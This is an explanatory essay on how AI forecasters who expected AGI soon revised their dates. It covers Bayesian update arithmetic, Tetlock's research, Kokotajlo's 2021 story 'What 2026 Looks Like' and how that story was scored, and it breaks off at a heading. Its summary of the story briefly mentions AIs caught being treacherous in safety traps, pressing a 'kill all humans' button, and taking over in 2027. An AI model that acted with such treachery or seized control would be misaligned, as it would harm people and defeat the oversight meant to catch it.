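# How forecasters who expected AGI soon revised their dates when predicted AI milestones arrived late

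## What it means for a prediction to be late, and what a fair revision looks like

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forecasters define it differently, so a date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition. Some forecasters expected AGI before 2030, and a few of them also published dates for the milestones they expected along the way. Daniel Kokotajlo has left the fullest record of such predictions. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story, and he later worked at OpenAI. In April 2025 he and several co-authors followed it with "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027.

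Some of the dates in the AI 2027 scenario have passed, and not everything arrived on time. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, also moved its AGI dates later, then moved them earlier again in 2026. When the dates moved later, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responds to this and similar coverage, which it says contained "substantial errors". Whether a later date is an admission of error depends on what the forecaster originally claimed.

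### Timelines, medians, modes and signposts

A timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone. People usually quote only the median date, by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect half of all milestones to arrive after their median dates, so one late arrival does not by itself mean the forecaster made a mistake.

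The modal year is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely. In most AGI timelines it comes before the median, because the forecaster keeps some probability for decades of delay. Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Another co-author, Eli Lifland, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that basically the whole team put 2027 at or near the mode. Anyone who reads the title as a median date will therefore conclude too soon that the forecast is late.

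A signpost is an observable event that a forecaster names in advance as evidence for or against a timeline. Many of the signposts in this debate are readings of the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled human would need, not the time the AI takes. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it has to succeed more often. The "AI 2027" forecasters also use the measure in their forecasting model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that METR's coding horizons helped to set their forecast for when the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, so a surprising METR result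 can change their dates almost mechanically.

### One forecast, followed year by year

Suppose a forecaster makes the forecast in the first row of the table below in January 2025. The numbers are invented, but the shape is typical. The lower rows show the same forecast updated after one and two years without AGI, assuming the forecaster learns nothing else.

| Date of forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later | Median date | AGI by end of 2027 |
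|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10% | 15% | 20% | 12% | 8% | 35% | May 2028 | 45% |
| January 2026 | – | 16.7% | 22.2% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | October 2028 | 38.9% |
| January 2027 | – | – | 26.7% | 16% | 10.7% | 46.7% | September 2029 | 26.7% |

In the first row, the modal year is 2027. The probabilities add up to 45% by the end of 2027 and 57% by the end of 2028, so the 50% mark falls five twelfths of the way through 2028, at about the end of May.

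Now 2025 passes without AGI. The forecaster had given that year a 10% chance, so each remaining probability is divided by 0.9 to make the total 100% again. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, requires no other change here. The median moves five months later, to about October 2028, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything.

A second empty year costs the median another ten months or so. A third would push it out into the "later" column, and where it lands then depends on how the forecaster spread that 35%. If it was even over the ten years from 2030 to 2039, the new median is early 2032, nearly two and a half years later than the one before. From outside this would look like a forecaster in full retreat. In fact every step follows from numbers written down in January 2025. (There is also a steadier version: someone who gives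 AGI the same chance every year, so long as it has not yet come, will see their median slip by exactly one year per year for ever. "Always ten years away" can be a perfectly consistent belief.)

The probability of AGI by a fixed date, by contrast, should have no predictable drift. In January 2025 the forecaster gives a 45% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, which includes a 10% chance that it arrives during 2025. If AGI arrives that year, the 45% rises to 100%; if it doesn't, the figure falls to 38.9%. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 38.9% = 45%, the same as the starting figure. The two must match because a forecaster who expects the figure to fall on average should lower it now. A quantity with no predictable drift is called a martingale, and *Divisible Updating*, a theory paper on how people revise beliefs, lists the martingale property among the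 properties of Bayesian updating.

An honest forecaster should expect their median date to move later in nine cases out of ten, so such a move does not prove bad faith.

The no-drift rule needs an adjustment before it can be used as a test, though. We only argue about late AGI in worlds where AGI has not arrived, and in those worlds the fixed-date probability does fall every year, as the last column shows. A fair test subtracts the part of each revision that non-arrival alone explains, and the remainders should average zero. If they keep going in the same direction, the forecaster is under-reacting, because they could have predicted the next revision and should have made it already. It takes a fairly long run of revisions to show this, because four in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight if each were a fair coin flip, and because a single large revision the other way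 can properly balance many small ones.

The part of a revision that waiting doesn't explain can be large. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025, according to his own list in the LessWrong discussion of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Seven months of waiting can explain only a small part of that four-year shift. He attributed the rest mainly to corrections in his group's forecasting model and to results from its successor.

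Dates that move later and then back again raise the opposite suspicion. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, showed that a Bayesian's beliefs should on average move only as much as her uncertainty shrinks. They measure movement by the squared change in a probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p). In the example above, the expected movement over 2025 and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.034. Someone whose probability goes from 45% to 25% and back to 45% has moved by 0.08 in total but is as uncertain as before. This can happen once through bad luck with the evidence, but a forecaster who does it habitually is reacting to noise.

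The same person can make both mistakes. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. If this carries over to AI forecasting, forecasters would probably make too much of each new benchmark score and too little of the clear failure of a prediction they had relied on.

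### What a missed signpost should cost

Non-arrival is the crudest kind of evidence. Signposts can say more, provided the forecaster has settled beforehand what they would mean.

In January 2026, the same forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 38.9% chance, or odds of 7 to 11. In this invented example, a signpost was due by the end of 2025, and the forecaster had given it an 80% chance of appearing on time if AGI is coming by the end of 2027, and a 40% chance if it is not. The signpost's failure to appear therefore had a 20% chance if AGI is coming by then and a 60% chance if it is not, so the odds should fall by a factor of three, to 7 to 33, or 17.5%. If the signpost had appeared on time, the odds would have doubled to 14 to 11, or 56%.

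The revision here depends on the gap between 80% and 40%. If the forecaster had thought the signpost equally likely in both worlds, missing it should not have moved the date. A forecaster can therefore get many such details wrong without having reason to change the date. But forecasters rarely publish the two conditional probabilities, so they can decide afterwards that a missed signpost never mattered much.

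### How experts defend failed forecasts

The main evidence on how people use that freedom comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his 2005 book "Expert Political Judgment". He traces the project to arguments about the Soviet Union in the 1980s. American liberals feared that Reagan was pushing Moscow back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither camp predicted Gorbachev's reforms. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalled that nearly everyone still felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives felt this, he said, because they now believed American pressure had forced the change.

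Tetlock began collecting forecasts in a form he could score. Over almost twenty years, about 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes the method. Each question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration, meaning that events an expert calls 10% likely should happen about 10% of the time, and for discrimination, which rewards giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

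The experts barely beat a "chimp" that gives every outcome one chance in three. They did better than Berkeley undergraduates but worse than simple rules that extend the recent past. They were also overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that events the experts rated 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. In Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, the economist Bryan Caplan cites a worse figure from Tetlock's work, reporting that experts who called themselves at least 80% certain were right 45% of the time.

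Tetlock sorted forecasters by style of thinking, using Isaiah Berlin's labels. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, while "foxes" combine many small and conflicting ones. Foxes did better on both scores and revised more honestly. Tetlock had experts say in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view of the world was correct and how likely if a rival view was. From those answers he computed, much as in the signpost example, how far each result ought to move them. After a failed forecast, foxes moved 59% of that amount and hedgehogs 19%, and some hedgehogs grew more confident in the view that had just failed. A forecaster who should fall from 38.9% to 17.5% would end at about 26% if they revised like a fox and about 35% if they revised like a hedgehog.

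LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter summary for investors, also gives the figures for revisions after a success. Foxes moved 60% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 80%. Foxes therefore revised too little by about the same degree after successes and failures, while hedgehogs made nearly the full revision after successes and hardly any after failures.

They paid so little because they had defences ready. Tetlock sorted these into seven kinds:

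- the test of the forecast was flawed
- an improbable outside shock intervened
- it was a close call ("almost right")
- the forecast was right and only the timing was off
- the future is hopelessly unpredictable anyway
- it was the right mistake to make, given the stakes
- it was bad luck

Any of the seven can be true in a given case, which makes it hard to catch their misuse. Three matter most for AGI dates.

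"Off on timing" is a fairly good defence for someone who predicted that a regime would fall but named the wrong year, since most of the claim still holds. A timeline predicts only timing, so a forecaster who says "right, only early" about a date for AGI has conceded the miss. They can keep only the separate claim that AGI is coming by the route they described. A delay is respectable if the forecaster put real probability on later years beforehand, as the forecaster in the table did.

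The "almost right" defence has a better claim to partial credit, since we learn something quite different from an event that arrives two months late than from one that never arrives. When Tetlock gave such credit, the gap between hedgehogs and foxes narrowed, but it closed only when the credit was implausibly generous. More tellingly, experts who had been wrong often said they were nearly right, arguing for instance that the 1991 coup against Gorbachev might have saved Soviet communism. Experts who had been right hardly ever conceded that they were nearly wrong, and Collins notes that almost nobody asked for a rival's near miss to be forgiven too.

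People who think AGI is dangerous naturally defend a forecast that was too early as "the right mistake", because an early warning does less harm than a late one. That may well justify publishing the warning, but it has no bearing on whether the probability was well calibrated.

Tetlock's results need care when applied to the AI forecasters, who publish under their own names and in some cases build models. His experts were filling in a survey, often off the top of their heads, with no risk of public embarrassment. But one of his findings is closely relevant to AI forecasting. Picturing a future in detail makes it feel likelier, even to careful people. When he had experts split a question into detailed scenarios, such as the different ways Canada might break up over Quebec, the probabilities they gave to the branches added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes, when they should have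 added up to 1. Lifland acknowledges in the AXRP interview that each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, but his team accepted this because working things out in detail has a value of its own.

### Five questions to put to the record

From the arithmetic and from Tetlock's experts one can draw up a short list of things to check whenever a forecaster's date comes due.

1. Did the forecaster state the marker beforehand? Tetlock's experts tended to remember giving higher probabilities to what happened than they in fact had, so only a dated text counts.

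2. Did the grader keep to the wording? Something due by the end of 2025 that arrives in March 2026 is a miss. The grader can add that it was three months late, but that belongs in a separate column.

3. Did the forecaster's belief move in the direction the evidence pointed? One has to set aside the slip that non-arrival produces by itself, and also any change in the definition of the milestone, which can move a date with no change of belief at all.

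4. Was the move in proportion? This is the hardest to answer, since it needs the conditional probabilities that forecasters seldom publish. Often the best one can do is to ask whether a revision was far larger or far smaller than the forecaster's own earlier statements would imply.

5. Did the forecaster treat hits and misses alike? Someone who counts an early success as strong evidence for short timelines cannot wave away a late milestone of the same kind as noise. The rule extends to opponents. If a milestone that comes two months late is "almost right" for the person who predicted it, then a sceptic who said that AI would not reach some other milestone by a given date, and lost by two months, was almost right as well.

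## The 2021 story "What 2026 Looks Like" and the markers its author set

Kokotajlo wrote the first of his dated forecasts while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes advanced AI might bring. He posted it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, an internet forum whose users had long argued about AI risk. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 about a year earlier and would release ChatGPT nearly sixteen months later.

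In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022 as he expected it to go, then wrote each following year up to 2026, taking the earlier years as given. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most authors do. He also hoped that having to supply details would show him what he didn't know. Apparently it did, since he admits that he found his own text implausible at several points and kept it because he could think of nothing better.

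A story in which each year builds on the last is unlikely to prove right throughout. If each year had a 70% chance of going roughly as written, given the years before it, the whole story would have a 17% chance. Kokotajlo said he fully expected the world to diverge from the story quickly. He challenged anyone who counted the divergence against his judgment to produce an equally detailed story from 2021. That is a reasonable way to compare two forecasters, but a critic can point out that a dated claim failed without having written a rival story.

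One reader worried that someone writing a future history in two-year steps might tell much the same story as someone writing in one-year steps, but spread it over twice the time. Kokotajlo was partly protected against this because he built the story around trends in model size and computing costs, but many of its social and political developments weren't based on such trends.

### What happens in the story

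In the story's 2022, GPT-3 is obsolete. The large companies have models of about the same size that learn from images and video as well as text, and they fine-tune them (train them further for a particular job) to answer questions or make conversation. People pay for chatbots because they are fun, though intellectuals consider them shallow. Programmers also begin to build what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", in which several copies of a model divide up a job as office workers would. His example was an assistant, still only a dream in 2022, that you could tell to buy a USB stick. It would pass the request to a "smart buyer" component, which would search the web, perhaps compare some prices and place the order.

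In the story, the biggest models have half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) by 2023, about three times as many as GPT-3. Training one takes a year and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The hype is "insane", and venture capital pours into new apps, most of which don't work. Almost half of the people who worry about AI risk now think a point of no return will probably come by 2030. Self-driving cars still seem a long way off.

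The hype fades in 2024. Some of the apps begin to work, but companies spend their money refining their models rather than building substantially bigger ones. The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. New factories relieve the chip shortage, while America and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. The bureaucracies can write notes to themselves, but they get distracted and drift into gibberish, so people can easily get impressive results from them but struggle to get reliable ones. Russia and Western political campaigns use language models for persuasion. Internet platforms use them for censorship, and companies train chatbots to nudge users towards approved opinions.

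In the story's 2025, an AI plays the negotiation board game Diplomacy as well as human experts. Its builders put a large pretrained model inside a bigger system and trained the whole thing by trial and error. Companies now compete on making models run longer before they answer, rather than on size, because the models already have trillions of parameters. This is an odd jump, since no model was much larger than half a trillion the year before. Hardware and algorithms have each made training ten times cheaper than in 2020, so what cost a billion dollars then now costs ten million. Safety researchers set traps to catch AIs being treacherous, and some AIs press the "kill all humans" button. Hardly anyone is shocked, because people can get an AI to do almost anything with a little effort.

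In 2026, "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned". The technology from Diplomacy makes assistants useful for serious economic tasks, and people can now do whatever they hoped to do with GPT-3 in 2021. The stock market goes crazy and chips run short again, but world economic growth has not sped up. AI-powered propaganda has grown stronger surprisingly fast. The internet has split into four territories, under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin.

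The story's account of that year ends with a long passage on what Kokotajlo called "chatbot class consciousness". Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots and constantly ask them about their feelings. Training rewards interesting and consistent answers, so the chatbots learn to talk about pain, pleasure and an unjust system, and nobody can establish whether they really feel anything.

A grader could check the story's figure for the largest training run against an outside estimate, but whether hype is "insane" or politicians are in gridlock depends much more on the grader's judgment. The story still received a lot of praise. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten, "He got it all right", though he immediately qualified the statement.

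### Kokotajlo's dates up to 2022

The story gives no date for AGI. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a list of Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI going back to 2018, with the statement each one is based on. The entries relevant to this period follow.

| Date | AGI median | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | He gave 30% to human–machine parity by 2040; Lifland later guessed the median from this |
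| Early 2020 | about 2050 | He had moved to 40% for human-level AI by 2040; Lifland guessed again |
| November 2020 | 2030 | He gave about 50% to a "point of no return" by 2030 |
| August 2021 | about 2029 | His own figure, from December 2022 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | At the time he said only that his timelines had "shortened somewhat"; in February 2025 he said his median had been 2027 since 2022 |

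None of these entries quotes a median for AGI that Kokotajlo gave at the time. The medians for the first two depend on assumptions about the years after 2040. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, then 30% by 2040 implies a median of about 2061, and 40% implies about 2047. Lifland's 2050 is therefore fairly well supported, and his 2070 much less so. The November 2020 figure is for humanity losing control of its future, which could happen before anyone builds AGI or some time after. The entries therefore don't establish that Kokotajlo's date for AGI moved by exactly twenty years during 2020.

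All four revisions moved his date earlier, although time passing without AGI pushes a median later. By the test in the previous section, this weakly suggests that he was under-reacting in those years.

Kokotajlo's reasons for 2029 are easier to find than his reasons for 2027. In December 2022 he explained that his 2029 median came from "biological anchors", a style of model associated with the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing advanced AI will need by comparison with the human brain. He replaced the original values with ones he thought were better and got about 2029. He also said that he had used his timelines, along with trends and other models, to write the story, and concluded that "multiple lines of evidence are converging". The agreement between the model and the story is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's median helped shape the story.

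The move to 2027 is more puzzling. By December 2022 Kokotajlo was working at OpenAI, but he said that most of his update came from public information. Yet in replies under *What 2026 looks like* he also admitted that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than those the public could use. Meta's Cicero system, however, reached a high standard at Diplomacy that year, three years earlier than in the story. He thought the popularity of ChatGPT put things "basically on trend". These results don't obviously justify a two-year revision. He may well have had other reasons, but nobody can now check whether the revision was proportionate to the evidence.

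### The year he left out

Kokotajlo had planned to continue the story until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", and he posted the first five years to get feedback for writing the rest. Around December 2022, he wrote in a review of his own post that he had drafted 2027 and that AI takes over the world in that draft. He found takeover difficult and confusing to write about, so he posted the finished years and never got back to the rest.

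He wanted it on the record that the proper continuation had an AI takeover in 2027 and a singularity (an explosion of technological progress driven by AI) between 2027 and 2029. The earliest record of this claim is from December 2022, which is early enough to make it a real prediction, but a reader in August 2021 could not have known about it.

The draft also puts takeover about two years before his median date for AGI, even though the post's original title included the words "Daniel's median future". Perhaps the story places events earlier than he expected them, as detailed stories about the near future may tend to do. If takeover had not happened by the end of 2027, that would count against the draft without ruling out his 2029 median.

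Kokotajlo brought up the draft because he suspected that many people who expected AGI in twenty years or more had read his story and thought it "seems about right" without noticing what they were agreeing to. He asked them to list the abilities an AI would need to speed up AI research, or to take over, and then to look for any that the 2026 in his story did not already include, at least in a weak but fast-improving form.

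He argues first that AI in 2026 will be roughly as the story describes, and second that AI like that is one or two years away from transforming everything. The published part of the story tests only the first claim, so all its predictions could come true and AGI could still arrive a decade late.

Success in the first step could also be only weak evidence for an early date. As an invented example, suppose someone who expects AGI by 2030 had given the story's version of 2026 a 60% chance, and someone who expects it in 2050 had given it 50%. If 2026 matches the story, that favours the early date by only 6 to 5. It would be stronger evidence of Kokotajlo's skill in predicting the next few years of AI, which is a good reason to listen to him but doesn't establish the second step.

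The replies to his review suggest that the gap in expectations was small. One reader expected AGI in the mid-2030s, with its most dramatic effects in the 2050s or 2060s, and called Kokotajlo's ending nearly impossible. Kokotajlo asked for other disagreements, "ideally about what'll happen by 2026". The reader offered none, and the thread turned to whether self-copying machines could dismantle Mercury without melting.

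Kokotajlo's test of listing abilities also has a weakness. He counts an ability even if it exists only in weak form, and a sceptic may agree that every item on the list exists in weak form in 2026. People with short and long timelines disagree about how long it takes for a weak ability to become reliable.

### The argument about the USB stick

He gained a more determined opponent the same month, with the December 2022 LessWrong post *Updating my AI timelines*. Its author had offered earlier that year to bet against short timelines, but had changed their mind after using ChatGPT and for several other reasons. The post gave a median of about 2047 for AI that transforms the economy.

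Underneath, an anonymous commenter asked how many people with long timelines were left on the forum. The commenter had far longer timelines than average and gave "never" significant probability. The commenter wrote that it would be interesting to watch the "median less wrong timeline" clash with reality over the next few years. On 8 December Kokotajlo linked to his story and asked which parts the commenter disagreed with.

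The commenter went through the story year by year, noting that 2022 was nearly over and GPT still couldn't order a USB stick online. The predictions for 2023 seemed about right to the commenter. For 2024, the commenter rejected the idea that bureaucracies would do impressive things with patchy reliability, and doubted that such tools would do any task effectively on their own, because they get lost in details whenever a job needs much context. The commenter also expected the public to grow cynical about AI propaganda and so become partly immune to it. The commenter considered a hundredfold fall in training costs by 2025 implausible because chip production is so fragile, and expected the AIs of 2026 to still lack real understanding and keep "mysteriously failing" at practical work.

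Kokotajlo answered each point. He had never predicted that an AI would buy a USB stick in 2022, only that people would dream of it. He mostly conceded the point about propaganda and admitted that he had overestimated how hard Diplomacy would be, though he noted that Cicero's opponents hadn't known they were playing a machine. He stood by the hundredfold fall in costs. On 2024 he saw "a real disagreement". He expected bureaucracies to do some fairly autonomous things by then, such as buying the USB stick, which he expected "to work fine by 2024".

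If 2026 looked more or less as he had said, Kokotajlo wrote, "I will be saying that AGI is very near." He asked whether the commenter expected 2026 to look that way but denied that AGI would then be close, or didn't expect 2026 to look that way at all.

The commenter now roughly agreed with the predictions, apart from expecting a smaller economic impact, but didn't see why AGI would come soon afterwards. Kokotajlo told the commenter to retract the claim about a clash with reality, since the two of them expected nearly the same things to happen.

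He also explained his second step, in an answer he called hasty and incomplete. He argued that the coding and research assistants in his imagined 2026 could automate large parts of AI companies' search for better algorithms. He thought full automation was likely, but that a big speed-up would be enough, because each round of improvements would bring the next one sooner. The only important skill he could think of that AIs would still lack was controlling robots in messy places, and he thought they could do without it.

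The commenter withdrew the original remark as too vague to take literally and made three firmer predictions. Nobody would let AIs work unsupervised where correctness matters, for instance with full access to money or computing power. Applications would stay in a "twilight of almost working", with more articles about what might happen than things happening. AIs would handle only short, self-contained tasks and fail at tasks that need a long attention span or require balancing several complicated goals.

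Kokotajlo thanked the commenter for the clarification but warned that "goalpost-moving will still be a problem". He asked what counts as a domain where correctness matters, and whether the prediction would be wrong if there were an assistant that shops on Amazon with your permission, or a video-game companion with more than 100,000 paying users a day. He also asked whether a long attention span means a thousand steps of the model or a million.

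The commenter replied that a smart buyer could plausibly find you the best deal when you told it to buy a certain laptop, but that you could not plausibly tell it to buy a new laptop whenever a good enough one came out, give it your bank details and leave it alone. Some mistakes by a spam filter are tolerable, but a single mistake by an AI that orders a factory's materials can stop production.

By this point Kokotajlo and the commenter hardly disagreed about the USB stick. The commenter had at first doubted that such tools would manage any task on their own, but now found a simple version of the smart buyer plausible. Whether this was a clarification or a moved goalpost, they were now arguing about giving such tools ongoing, unsupervised authority over money, for which Kokotajlo had set no date.

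He was also stricter with the commenter's wording than with his own. He never said how often a purchase must succeed to "work fine", how closely 2026 had to resemble the story, or how many years away "very near" is. He said what he would conclude if 2026 matched the story, but not how much later he would move his AGI date if it didn't.

Elsewhere, Kokotajlo was clearer about how a result would change his forecast. When a reader mentioned a rumour that GPT-4 might have 32 trillion parameters, he replied that a dense model (one that uses all its parameters at every step) of that size by 2023 would surprise him and shorten his timelines, unless it performed worse than the scaling trends implied. No such model appeared.

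### When AI agents began to shop

"By 2024" could mean the start of 2024 or the end. Kokotajlo was discussing the 2024 chapter of his story, so the end is the more natural reading.

Anthropic came close to meeting that deadline. In October 2024 it released a version of its model Claude that could look at a computer screen, move the cursor and type, which is enough in principle to buy something from any online shop. But this was an experimental feature for developers, and Anthropic warned that it was error-prone.

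OpenAI launched Operator, an agent with its own web browser, in January 2025. It could search a shop's website and fill a basket, but it handed control back to the user to enter payment details and was supposed to ask before it placed an order. At first OpenAI offered it only to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. The company reported that the model behind Operator completed 58% of the tasks in WebArena, a test on mock websites that include an online shop, while people completed 78%. In July 2025 OpenAI built similar abilities into ChatGPT for subscribers on cheaper plans.

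So the prediction, as worded, was wrong. How late the milestone arrived depends on what "fine" means. A product that could sometimes buy a USB stick under supervision reached the public about a month after the deadline, but a product that fails on two errands in five does not work fine. If Kokotajlo meant that ordinary customers could rely on it to complete the errand, he was off by at least half a year, and probably more. If "by 2024" meant the start of that year, each delay is a year longer.

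The commenter's miss was just as narrow and should be treated the same way. Only weeks after the end of the year in question, Operator disproved the claim that such tools wouldn't do any task on their own.

Kokotajlo predicted faster progress in the comment than in the story, however. In *What 2026 looks like*, some apps start working in 2024, but assistants don't become good enough for serious economic tasks until 2026. An agent that could just about manage the shopping in early 2025 came later than he predicted in December 2022, but earlier than he predicted in August 2021.

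## How the 2021 story was scored

By February 2025, three of the five years in Kokotajlo's story were over, and a LessWrong user checked its predictions for those years. The result, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), appeared less than six weeks before "AI 2027". Some readers took the new scenario seriously only because of the old story. One such reader opens the blog post *On AI 2027* (2025) by admitting that they would normally have laughed at such a forecast and ignored it.

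### Thirty-five claims in an hour

The grader listed every claim in the chapters for 2022, 2023 and 2024 that could reasonably pass for a meaningful prediction. The 35 claims ranged from the size of the largest training run to "the hype is building". The grader scored each one for correctness and difficulty, on scales that the research firm Arb had used to assess famous futurists. A claim scored 0 for correctness if it was unambiguously wrong, 1 if it was a near miss or ambiguous, and 2 if it was unambiguously right. It scored 1 for difficulty if it was already generally known, 2 if it was expert consensus, 3 if it was speculative but on trend, 4 if it was above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 if it was prescient with no trend behind it.

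| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Claims | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The bottom line of the published table has 8 and 6 where the rows add up to 9 and 7. The likely reason is that the grader first found 33 claims, and then OpenAI's small model o3-mini picked out two more. Both were about 2022. One was that campaigns against vaccine hesitancy would be the first major use of AI persuasion, and the other was that the chatbot market would grow by more than 30% a year. If that explains the discrepancy, these are the only two claims about 2022 that didn't get full marks, and the story had a perfect first year until the grader added them. (A reader noticed the slip and proposed a corrected total of 37, which is also wrong.)

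The average mark for correctness has a similar problem. The grader reports 1.43 out of 2, but the rows add up to 47 points across 35 claims, an average of 1.34. Perhaps the higher figure comes from an earlier draft. The difference is too small to change anyone's opinion of the story.

Seven of the nine claims about 2022 were right, compared with seven of the sixteen about 2024. This drop is about what one would expect, since each chapter assumes that the previous ones came true. But with so few claims, a drop at least this large would occur about one time in nine even if claims about both years were equally likely to be right.

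For comparison, the grader quotes the average correctness score of 0.82 that Arb gave the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The grader calls the comparison "somewhat unfair" because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. Kokotajlo's 35 claims were about two years ahead.

The difficulty marks are more informative. The grader multiplied each claim's marks for correctness and difficulty to get what Arb called "smartness", which averaged 3.37 for Kokotajlo and 2.50 for Asimov. Dividing these figures by the average correctness marks gives the average difficulty of the claims that came true, with partly right claims counted as half. This is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov. So in this grader's opinion, most of the claims Kokotajlo got right were ones that experts already expected or that continued a visible trend.

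This fits Kokotajlo's recollection that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI told him in 2021 that the story seemed about right. He also thinks the best way to make unusually good predictions is to watch the right things before other people do and then extrapolate in fairly basic ways, which would mean he deserves credit mainly for knowing what to watch.

Kokotajlo had challenged critics to write their own stories, and one reader responded by spending half an hour on a list of predictions for the same years. The reader correctly predicted that AI models would pass the American bar exam in 2023 and that Elon Musk would return to AI development that year. Other predictions were poor, such as a best score of only about 40% in 2024 on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the leading models got more than 90%. Nobody seems to have scored the list, so we can't say who was the better forecaster,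 but it shows that Kokotajlo wasn't the only person in 2021 who could make specific and correct predictions about the next few years of AI.

### How far to trust the score

The grader spent an hour on 35 claims, less than two minutes on each, and worked mostly from intuition with an occasional quick search. The effect is visible in the evidence given for one of the story's best predictions, that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The grader listed it among the three most impressive claims, but cited a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fourteenth of the predicted number. A reader suggested xAI's Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵, and the grader switched to that. Another reader had pointed out better evidence in June 2024: 5 × 10²⁵ was exactly the central estimate that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, then gave for the largest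 run so far.

This claim was easy to check because it contained a number. Kokotajlo added the number soon after publishing the story, when the editor of an AI safety newsletter remarked that the story was mostly qualitative.

Most of the other claims are much vaguer, and equally informed people disagree about them. Another of the grader's three favourites was that companies wouldn't train anything substantially bigger in 2024. But when Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, she counted this claim among his misses because some companies did train bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed. He had also predicted that hype would fade in 2024 as the growth in chatbot users slowed. The grader considered this one of the two worst predictions, while a reader thought it "completely on the money".

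The third favourite prediction, that by 2023 revenue would be high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so, holds up better. Collier notes that OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of over $2 billion by the end of 2023, when training a leading model cost more than $100 million. But the prediction was only about revenue, so a company could fulfil it while losing a lot of money.

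The score also depends on what counts as a claim. One sentence about 2023 gives the biggest models' size, cost and training time, and how much of Nvidia's output they use, which a grader could count as one prediction or four. When o3-mini listed the story's predictions, it found 29, and the grader accepted 23 of them. The model merged several predictions that the grader had kept separate, and it left out the claim that AIs writing notes to themselves would drift into gibberish.

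Some of the 35 claims depend on each other, so they are not 35 separate tests. If companies train nothing bigger in 2024, the figure for the largest training run more or less follows, and Kokotajlo introduced it with the word "so". The claims about new chip factories and the end of the chip shortage would also be right or wrong together. A forecaster can therefore gain or lose several marks on one underlying trend.

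The more basic difficulty is that Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to these claims. If he had thought each one 50% likely, he should have expected 17 or 18 to come true, and 19 would be excellent calibration. If he had thought each one 80% likely, he should have expected 28, and he was badly overconfident unless all nine partly right claims count as successes. In the interview he said only that he had never been confident that everything in the story would happen, which fits either probability.

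Before publishing, the grader showed the scores to Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on "AI 2027", and changed several correctness marks as a result. The grader disclosed this and added that Lifland hadn't reviewed everything carefully and didn't endorse every score. Readers don't know which marks changed or whether they went up or down. There is no sign that Lifland pressed for leniency, but scores from a grader who had no contact with Kokotajlo's colleagues would have been more convincing.

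A second human grader would have helped most. The grader did have o3-mini mark the claims about 2022 and 2023, and its correctness marks differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. That difference probably reflects the model's limits more than the grader's mistakes, since the model's knowledge stopped in October 2023 and it couldn't search the web.

### Which way the misses went

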